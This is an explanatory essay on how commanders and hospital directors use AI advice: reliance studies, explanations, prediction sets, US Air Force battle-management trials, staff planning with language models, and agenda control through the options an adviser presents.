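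The 2019 experiment is unusually good evidence because it randomly assigned working analysts, though it had only one task. It is less direct evidence about plans, since an analyst choosing between explanations is trying to find out what is true, while a commander choosing between plans also has to decide what matters. The experiment shows that a sensible procedure for comparing alternatives can fail to help, possibly because people don't follow it as written. About half of Lussier's instructed groups didn't follow their instructions as written either.

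### When one plan is enough

Much of the disagreement is about when to narrow the choice. Lussier's Early Decision and the full version of Thunholm's method both start with several rough ideas and then develop one. The evidence against developing three detailed plans side by side is stronger than the evidence against considering three rough ideas.

How soon to narrow the options depends partly on expertise. In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the situation must have regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire commander who has been to hundreds of fires may meet both. Few hospital directors have evacuated a hospital even once, so a director has less reason to trust her first idea.

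A problem can also seem more familiar than it is. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who trained American units in Germany, warns that officers who have exercised six times in the desert will bring a desert plan to the hills and narrow tracks of Hohenfels. When he commanded a tank company there, an operations officer showed him on the map where his tanks should fire from, without noticing that a large hill stood between that position and the target. A head of nursing who had evacuated an inland hospital might forget, when planning for one on the coast, that the coast road floods. Considering a second option could make her look at the map again.

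Comparing options does not always help with an unfamiliar problem, though, because a staff that misunderstands the situation can draw up three bad plans. Pitts describes a battalion that had weeks to plan the capture of an airfield and produced little more than a route to it and a circle around it. After the exercise, the same officers sketched a much better plan in 15 minutes. They had needed to think harder about how to take the airfield, and two more plans like the first would not have helped.

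How much time the staff has matters less than what else they could do with it. Lussier recommends choosing early when several plans would work and success depends mainly on carrying one out without mistakes. He recommends a longer comparison when the choice itself largely determines the result and the options are easy to describe and compare. His example is another exercise from the same school, in which students choose one of six armoured vehicles. The director's choice between leaving and staying partly fits the second case, because she can describe both options in a sentence and cannot reverse either once the roads flood. How to load 200 patients is a planning problem, and her staff would do better to settle on one method and rehearse it.

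None of these tests covers a decision-maker who has not settled what she wants. Lussier's groups, for instance, all had the same task and scoring system. In the hospital's decision matrix, the weights determined whether staying or evacuating ranked first. A staff that gave the director only one of those plans would have chosen the weights for her. If she and the board have not agreed on the weights, she needs to see at least two plans that make the trade-off differently, even if preparing the second takes some time. If the board has already ordered everyone out, her staff can sketch a few ways to evacuate, pick one by hour 6 and spend the remaining time making it work.

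## How do people use AI advice given as an answer, an answer with reasons, or several candidates?

A second plan, like any advice, helps the director only if she uses it well. Researchers have studied how thousands of people use AI advice, mostly on small tasks such as judging a product review or finding the way out of a maze. These tasks have right answers, so the researchers could count how often people accepted wrong advice (*overreliance*) or rejected correct advice (*underreliance*).

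### Counting the mistakes

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, but it exaggerates the effect of the advice because people would have made some of the same mistakes alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw no advice were also wrong 52% to 54% of the time. When they could see the AI's answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. The advice therefore raised the error rate on these questions by 14 to 22 percentage points.

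Researchers can separate the two by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used a pair of measures designed for this:

- *Relative AI reliance* looks at cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
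- *Relative self-reliance* looks at cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose a nurse is initially wrong on 20 questions where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she is initially right on 10 questions where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer on only 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 40%, and she gives in to the AI too easily.

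Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to answer before they saw the advice. Having already thought about the question may change how people treat the advice, so these studies may underestimate overreliance in offices where the AI's answer comes first. Twenty of the 22 also used laypeople, which makes them a weak guide to how commanders or hospital directors behave.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a deeper objection, that these measures judge a decision by its outcome. If the director evacuates because of a 20% chance of flooding and the generators stay dry, she may appear to have relied too much on her adviser. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether she had reason to expect the adviser to do better than she would. That test is fairer, but it requires a record of how well she and the adviser have each done on similar decisions, and few hospitals evacuate often enough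 to have one.

### Answers with reasons

An adviser's reasons ought to help people notice when its answer is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so nobody could do very well just by copying it.

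On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. Giving reasons did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Reasons tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

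Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the two most likely answers, which is closer to giving options. In a pilot on the beer reviews, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw reasons for one answer, but they also benefited less from right advice. In the main study, neither version was significantly better. A third version argued for the second answer only when the AI was unsure of the first. As intended, people then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not improve, which would also have required them to work out better answers.

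Language models can write reasons that are much more persuasive than a few highlighted words. In the tutoring study, GPT-4 wrote a short justification for each answer, which significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. With justifications, the tutors, for example, accepted 75% of wrong answers, up from 66%, and rejected 16% of right ones, down from 21%. Accuracy did not change significantly, although people spent 10 to 12 seconds on each question instead of 6 or 7.

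The trained tutors were also less accurate overall than the untrained participants, because they overrode the AI more often when it was right. Their expertise made them more confident about disagreeing with the AI but no better at judging when they should. But the tutors were 22 on average, so the result may not generalize to people with decades of experience.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence* by putting source documents next to the AI's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims each, such as that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and confidence, and could click to open two documents. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third had no written explanation.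 Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts but only 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They said they used the documents most. In the group without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people evidently used the explanation in place of the evidence.

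The study's design made it easy to be careful, because half of the verdicts were wrong and participants lost nothing by choosing "do more research." The hospital director would lose hours by choosing it. Still, only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources, which suggests that the director is much more likely to read the maintenance report if it is on the same screen as the advice.

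### What it costs to check

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by theorizing that reasons help people decide only if they make the answer easier to verify. In their maze example, if a computer reports only that there is a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the computer also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier research. The AI's reasons let people verify its answer in only five of them, and in those five, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. People working with the AI also did better in three other results, but there they did as well with just the answer and a confidence figure. Fok and Weld themselves decided which reasons let people verify the answer, so the list supports their theory but doesn't test it independently.

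*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from five experiments with 731 people. Participants picked the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In small mazes, drawing the suggested route made no difference to overreliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the drawn route reduced overreliance. A route written in words ("left, up, right") did no better than a bare answer, because it was tedious to follow.

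People therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of agreeing without checking. Two other results support this. Overreliance fell when the researchers raised the reward for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents. And when the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the wrong advice. Real advice rarely marks its errors so clearly, but this result suggests that people readily reject bad advice once they can see what is wrong with it.

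The director can check some reasons much faster than others. She can confirm "the ambulance company has 20 vehicles free" with a telephone call, but she might need a week to check "evacuation is the safest course for frail patients", and the storm would be over by then.

A recommendation is also hard to verify because it implies that one plan is better than the others. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. If the computer draws only the route to the exit it recommends, the person can see that the route works but can't tell whether another is shorter. They predict that people would do better if the computer drew the best route to each exit. They didn't test this, but the director would likewise be unable to tell whether another plan was better if she saw only the reasons for evacuating.

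Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect how the system reached its answer, as long as a person can check them. The director can telephone the company without knowing why the system mentioned the ambulances. But she cannot check in advance what the hurricane will do, so even fully verifiable advice can turn out badly.

### Keeping the answer back

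Another way to make people think is to delay the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos call this *cognitive forcing* in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and reasons immediately. Others had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

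| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people would still have done better on these questions without any advice. Across all the questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing, 56% with immediate advice and 42% without advice. Since forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice but barely changed overall accuracy, it must also have reduced the benefit of right advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

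Experts may instead use AI advice too little. Some studies found that radiologists used an AI's advice less when they read the X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion, even though the AI was more accurate. A military decision brief also delays the answer, though more mildly, by putting the recommendation last.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI advice often leave out the answer. He describes two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But nobody in the audience had to make a decision with Prudence's help, and Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that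 required more effort from them.

Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*. He starts from the same research on experts as Klein, in which experienced people use intuition to identify a few likely possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each one. A system that gives an answer interrupts this process and may fix their attention on one possibility. Miller recommends his approach for rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The director's decision fits that description, except that the director may not have enough time.

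In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in two experiments. Members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, using facts such as its age and location. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence behind it. Another saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without an answer.

The system measured each piece of evidence by its *weight*, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a possibility were true with how likely it would be otherwise:

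weight of evidence = log [ *p*(evidence if the possibility is true) / *p*(evidence if it is false) ]

Suppose the director's engineer finds an old watermark on the generator room wall. He thinks there is a 60% chance of finding one in a building that will flood in this storm, and a 15% chance in one that won't. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.4. If the chance of a flood was 20% before, the odds were one to four. Multiplying them by 4 makes them even, which raises the chance to 50%. A negative weight would have lowered it.

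People who saw the evidence for every price made more accurate judgments and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation, though they missed right advice slightly more often. They missed right advice much less often than people who saw evidence for only one answer without being told what it was. This controlled comparison is good evidence for evaluative AI, but Miller co-wrote the study, and the task was to guess a price rather than choose a plan.

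Anyone who added up the weights could still work out which price the system favoured. Adding them is also risky, because it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If a watermark and a rusty pipe both came from the same burst tank, the engineer would overestimate the danger by counting each one in full. Le and colleagues let people reduce or ignore the weight of evidence they think is irrelevant, so the engineer could correct this if he noticed it.

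Others have applied the approach to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that shows the evidence in a photograph for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. A clinical case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), warns that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The extra work is easier to justify for a doctor with one difficult patient than for one with a hundred scans to read.

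### Short lists that usually contain the answer

A system can also narrow the possibilities without choosing among them. A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 92% of the time. In the usual method, conformal prediction, developers run the system on several hundred cases with known answers and record the probability it gave each right answer. They then find a cut-off that 92% of those probabilities meet. If the cut-off is 5%, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 5%. The list is longer when the system spreads its probability over more answers.

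The promised rate is an average over many cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. A hospital could get a useful list of possible diagnoses this way, but not a list of evacuation plans with a 92% guarantee, because nobody has records of several hundred similar evacuations with known best plans.

Trials of prediction sets have had mixed results. In a randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui, Kumar and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people were more accurate with prediction sets, which vary in length, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Varying the length helps because a short list is a sign that the system is fairly sure.

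*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Kamali and Hullman, 2024) found that people labeling easy pictures did no better with prediction sets, which list several possible labels, than with the system's single best guess, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped with pictures unlike those the system had been trained on, especially when the list was short.

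*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) found in a study of 2,751 people that participants were more accurate when they had to choose from a list of candidate answers than when they could also give an answer that wasn't on it.

### When options make the result worse

These results fit a simple calculation, which is the main objection to giving people options. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time. Anyone who always follows it will also be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the adviser gives a short list that contains the right answer 92% of the time, and *q* is the chance that a person picks the right answer when it is there. If the person always chooses from the list:

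accuracy with the list = 0.92 × *q*

This is higher than 80% only if *q* is more than 0.80 ÷ 0.92, or about 87%. A person who picks correctly 80% of the time when the list contains the right answer would be right only 74% of the time overall. The list includes the right answer 12 percentage points more often than the single recommendation does, but the person loses about 18 points by picking wrongly.

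The person might sometimes find the right answer even when the list omits it. If that happened in a quarter of those cases, it would add two percentage points, and *q* would have to be above about 85%. A longer list would contain the right answer more often but would also be harder to choose from.

The required skill also rises as the adviser improves:

| Adviser's accuracy | List contains the right answer | Person must pick correctly more than |
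|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 71% of the time |
| 80% | 92% | 87% of the time |
| 95% | 98% | 97% of the time |

Marking the adviser's favourite on the list protects people who would otherwise guess, because they can accept it and be right 80% of the time. But people can gain little by disagreeing with it. In 100 decisions, the favourite is right in 80, another answer on the list is right in 12, and the right answer is missing from the list in 8. A person who rejects one in ten of the correct favourites gets 8 of those decisions wrong, and must pick the right answer in 8 of the 12 to break even.

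The tutoring study shows how easily people fall short of this. Its AI was right 80% of the time, but the groups it assisted averaged between 70% and 77% accuracy, so participants would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. They were given one answer rather than a list, but they too lost accuracy because they could not tell well enough when to disagree. GPT-4 is now an old model, and unaided disagreement with a stronger one would be even harder to justify on questions like these.

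A person who can check an adviser's answers can be more accurate than either would be alone. Suppose she is right 60% of the time alone, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and she can reliably tell whether its answer is correct. She accepts the 80% that are right and solves the other 20% herself. If those are no harder for her than the rest, she gets 60% of them right, which adds 12 percentage points and brings her accuracy to 92%. Fok and Weld use the same arithmetic to show that even an adviser who is usually wrong can help someone who can recognise its right answers.

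If a task has a right answer, the AI is better at it than the user, and the user can't check the result, a single answer is probably the best form of advice. A list would mostly give the user more chances to pick a wrong answer.

### Decisions without an answer key

The calculation works only if the same answer is right for everybody. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on groups between *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably right answer, and *judgmental* tasks, which do not. Working out how many patients fit in 20 ambulances is an intellective task, while deciding whether a death on the road is worse than a death in a flood is a judgmental one.

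Suppose 100 hospital directors faced the same storm with the same building. The plan that ranks first in the hospital's decision matrix depends on how much weight each director gives to safety in the storm. If 60 of them gave it enough weight to rank evacuation first, an adviser that told everyone to evacuate would give the other 40 the wrong advice, even if all its facts were correct. If the directors instead saw both plans and the weight at which the ranking changes, and nine in ten recognised which side of it they were on, 90 would choose the plan that suited them.

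An adviser could also ask each director for her weights and then recommend one plan. That would work if she knew them, but a director who has never had to trade road deaths against flood deaths may not have any until she sees the two plans side by side.

The other reply concerns facts that the adviser lacks. The head of nursing may know that half the night shift have children at a school in the flood zone and will not come in. An AI that has read every forecast and staff rota could still miss this, so its accuracy in cases where it had all the facts would be a poor guide to its accuracy here. This reply will get weaker as AI systems gain access to more of a hospital's records and messages. She could also tell the AI herself, but only if she realises that the fact matters. A recommendation to stay would not necessarily prompt her to mention it, but a plan that included the line "assumes that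 30 nurses report for the night shift" probably would.

Overreliance is harder to detect in decisions that rest on judgment, because there is no wrong answer to count. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured influence instead, by comparing what 47 people wrote about a short story with the AI's suggestion. People who saw a complete suggested answer wrote something closer to it. Some people saw only an outline, but always for a different writing task, so the study can't show whether the form of the advice or the task made the difference. Writing something similar to good advice is not a mistake, but a director who reads a finished recommendation may later find it hard to tell how much of her judgment is her own. She could take a minute to write down which way she is leaning before she opens the advice, so that she has something to compare her later judgment with.

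Most serious decisions mix the two kinds of question, and the director can treat each kind differently. If the system has a better record than her staff at estimating how high the water will rise or how long 200 patients take to load, she should use its figures unless she can point to a fact it didn't have. It would be a mistake to ask for three candidate flood heights and pick the one that feels right. A second plan is useful for the other kind of question, such as how much danger on the road she will accept to avoid danger in the building.

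## What has happened when AI does staff work for commanders?

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools mainly on questions whose answers an expert can check, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel and the right weapon to strike a target. Planners at a US headquarters in Japan asked language models how to define the headquarters' own job, a question with no correct answer. Both groups quickly got plausible plans but needed people to find the flaws in them.

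### Six thousand plans in an hour

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software developers spend about two weeks building and testing tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign their targets and other tasks. American and Canadian personnel took part in the first trial, in April 2025 (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, 2025). The Air Force said afterwards that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

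In DASH-2, in summer 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to pick the best available weapon system for destroying a given target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

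Henley describes the tools' accuracy as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. For instance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, even though clouds can hide a target from the weapon's sensor.

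Both statements can be true if people made mistakes just as often. But the same error rate causes more trouble in a longer list. If one plan in ten is unworkable, a staff that writes three plans has a 27% chance of including at least one bad one, while a list of 300 will contain about 30. Breaking Defense points out that the errors were also subtle, so finding and correcting them takes more expertise.

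### 97% against 48%

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action. Teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan how to carry out an airstrike, move aircraft whose base was damaged, or protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

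That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the other tools or for the best human team. The winning company's developers had also prepared its data by hand before the trial, putting all the figures into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something the software could use.

The people had a harder time, partly by design. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that he wanted them under pressure and outside their normal training. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. One enlisted participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.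 Real battles are also stressful and unfamiliar, so the test was fair in some ways, but 48% is probably too low for experienced planners working on problems they know.

The trial was also a weak test of the fault that Claude described in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay themselves.

The only measure of quality the Air Force reported was viability. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains this as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to the planners' test of feasibility. A viable plan can still risk more aircrew than necessary, and 300 viable plans may include only a few that differ in ways that matter to a commander.

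First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She was describing how finished those plans were, whereas the 97% is the share of plans that could work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

In May 2026 the Air Force began linking steps in an experiment called MASH. One company's tool identified what was in the area, another's matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third's generated courses of action. A captain said his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Linking tools brings back the problem of layering, because if the first tool mistakes a fishing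 boat for a warship, the other two can produce a viable plan to sink it.

The Air Force's latest official report, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026), gives no new viability figure. It quotes Ohlund as saying that future trials will use ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". A viability rate will not be enough to judge those trials, because two viable plans can involve different sacrifices.

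### Three roles at US Forces Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, worked on such a problem at US Forces Japan. The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how he and his colleagues used language models while planning the command's transformation. They worked largely on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and also tried other companies' models.

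The planners asked the AI for ways to define the command's roles, missions and functions. Each answer grouped the tasks neatly and gave a plausible story, but each failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one role above another that was equally important. New versions took so little effort to produce that the planners could generate several, see where each one failed, and ask why.

The planners concluded that no single definition would fit. They recommended accepting three roles, each with its own missions and functions, instead of offering the commander the best definition or a choice among the leading ones. The commander could then set priorities within each role without ranking the roles against each other. This recommendation was not on any of the models' lists, and the planners reached it by working out why everything on those lists had failed.

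Suppose the hospital director asks a model for an overall storm plan and it gives her three. The first prioritises the 200 patients and closes the emergency department. The second prioritises the town and keeps every doctor in the building. The third prioritises reopening quickly and sends the doctors inland with the patients so that engineers can protect the equipment. Each plan reads well on its own, but comparing them shows that they put the same doctors in different places, so she and the board have to decide where the doctors go.

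A single well-written plan could have hidden that choice. It might list "protect patients", "serve the town" and "preserve the building" as equal priorities, with tasks under each. Nobody would object to it on Monday, but on Wednesday night, with only one generator working, whoever was on duty would have to decide which priority came first.

Denzel mainly warns about plans like that. Language models readily produce balanced objectives and task lists that look complete, and he has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. He wants staffs to present each AI-generated framing with an analysis of where it fails. He also argues that better data or prompts cannot solve the problem, because setting priorities is the commander's choice. He seems right that the commander has to choose, but a good model might well point out the conflict over the doctors if asked.

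His account comes from live planning, which makes it more relevant to commanders than a classroom exercise. But he is one planner describing his own work, and no second team planned without AI, so it is hard to know whether experienced planners would have reached the same recommendation anyway.

### "The machine said it was okay"

Teams at the US Army War College had less success with a language model in two wargames in July 2025. They used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about the Pacific in which the organisers discouraged one team from using the system at the start. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

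The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call this *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees.

Denzel's planners used language models to generate several framings so that they could look for faults in them, while the War College players worked from the first plan the models gave them. That may explain the different results, but the teams also differed in experience, time and task.

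In the other exercise, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals after an imagined Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it dropped out of the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI, by design, cannot reason its way to something without precedent. One exercise with GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, cannot support such a broad claim. The students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise shows how a tool that reads the same papers as the staff can overlook the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College is running more games.

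CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to train operators in a system's limits, recertify units regularly, and record both software faults and user mistakes. These records would help a headquarters find out whether "the machine said it was okay" was one player's isolated lapse or a recurring problem.

### Faster options and smaller staffs

In June 2026, before the trials had finished, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The agents turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They do not select or strike targets themselves. The department promised rigorous testing but published no test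 results with the announcement.

A defence intelligence official from outside the programme said in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. Getting options within seconds can matter a great deal when a missile launcher is about to move, but it would have made little difference to Denzel's commander, who had to decide what the headquarters was for.

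The Maven Smart System, through which Denzel's team reached Claude, lets a user compare ways to strike a target. In public demonstrations, it compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Those figures help a user decide how to carry out a strike, but not whether the strike is worth making. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that AI tools had greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. Campaigns can fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that the tools gave bad advice, but faster targeting was evidently not enough for the campaign to succeed.

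Richards and Arrington want to redesign the staff itself, shrinking the part that produces information and keeping most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. It also has fewer people to take over when a network link fails or a section chief is lost in a crisis. They propose that the Pentagon first test different designs at one headquarters.

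They would start with the *running estimate*, a staff section's continuous assessment of whether the operation is going to plan and whether the next one is possible. They chose it because the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need. That finding comes from *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 Center for Army Lessons Learned paper by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues. The paper draws on observers at several large exercises but does not count how often this happens.

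Villanueva and colleagues mostly blame staffs that present raw data without analysing it. At the hospital, the transport manager might report that 14 of 20 ambulances are available. If all 20 can move everybody in 36 hours, the director needs to hear that 14 will leave about 44 patients in the building when the storm arrives, even if they start at hour 20. They recommend giving conclusions, recommendations and risks first, and keeping the calculations ready for anyone who wants to check them.

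Software could redo that sum every time an ambulance broke down. But the paper also mentions commanders who cannot or will not say what information they need, and junior officers who do not know the operation's context. Faster estimates would not help a director who had never told anyone that she cared most about the patients on ventilators.

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, would divide the work differently. He thinks that AI will consistently beat people at sending a task to the right office, and that analysis is the riskiest step to automate. Canter argues that a staff that copies its analysis from a model cannot explain how it reached its conclusions. He wants officers to frame the problem themselves before they use AI to break it down, and suggests a dedicated AI devil's advocate to criticise the plan.

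His advice is hard to reconcile with starting at the running estimate, since turning raw information into a judgment is analysis. Letting the software do the arithmetic while an officer must explain the result may resolve part of the disagreement. The transport manager does not need to calculate the figure of 44 patients by hand, but somebody should know that it assumes every ambulance makes the trip as quickly as planned.

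### Checking three hundred plans

If an officer needs one minute to check a plan, reviewing the 6,000 plans that one DASH-2 company produced in an hour would take 100 hours, and reviewing the 300 for one problem would take five hours. The officer therefore has to let software shorten the list.

The Air Force distinguishes between a human *in the loop*, who helps to create the decision, and a human *on the loop*. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, by Ohlund, explains that with a human on the loop, the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the human makes some final decisions. The Air Force insists that a person will always decide, but when there are hundreds of options, that person will in practice be on the loop, because nobody can rank 300 plans in the time available.

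Checking only the top three plans takes three minutes, but the ranking may repeat the planning tool's mistake. Suppose 30 of the 300 plans use infrared weapons under cloud, and the ranking software ignores the weather and ranks plans with cheaper weapons higher. If the infrared weapons are the cheapest, the top three plans could all be useless even though 90% of the list is sound. The viability rate for a whole list is therefore a poor guide to the few plans a commander sees, and the Air Force should measure the rate separately for the top-ranked plans.

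An officer with an hour to spare could check 60 plans chosen at random from the list. If all 60 were sound, the officer could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 plans on the list were bad. That would help the officer decide whether to trust the tool next week, but the top plan could still be bad.

Looking for the cause of an error is more efficient than looking for every example of it. According to Henley, one change to one algorithm in DASH-2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. On a list of 6,000, that would mean at least 1,200 fewer bad plans. At the hospital, a nurse who saw one ventilator patient assigned to a school bus could have the software reject every schedule that put powered equipment on a bus.

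Someone still has to recognise when the AI's output is wrong. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said at the same conference as Claude that uses of AI should stay narrow at first, so that operators have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. This is also a reason to be careful about shrinking staffs. The officers who used to write the estimates by hand may be the most likely to notice a wrong one, and a headquarters that lets them go would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

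Checking takes time, but in DASH-3 the AI tools saved about 18 minutes per problem. A battle manager could spend ten of those minutes checking the leading plan and still finish well ahead of a team working by hand. Denzel thinks commanders should use the time AI saves to slow down, because it takes time to find out where they need to make a judgment.

Checking the plans on the list will not reveal one that is missing, such as keeping the patients on the upper floors. Wilcox and Metcalf, like Canter, advise people to think about a problem before giving it to an AI system.

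## Can an adviser steer the decision through the options it offers?

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing which options to present, without saying anything false. Political scientists call this *agenda control*. When a commander sees only the top three of 300 plans, that selection can influence the choice even if nobody meant it to.

### Ninety per cent or nothing

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) set out the standard model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They considered local referendums in which a school board, for example, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. A board that wants to spend as much as possible will therefore propose the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

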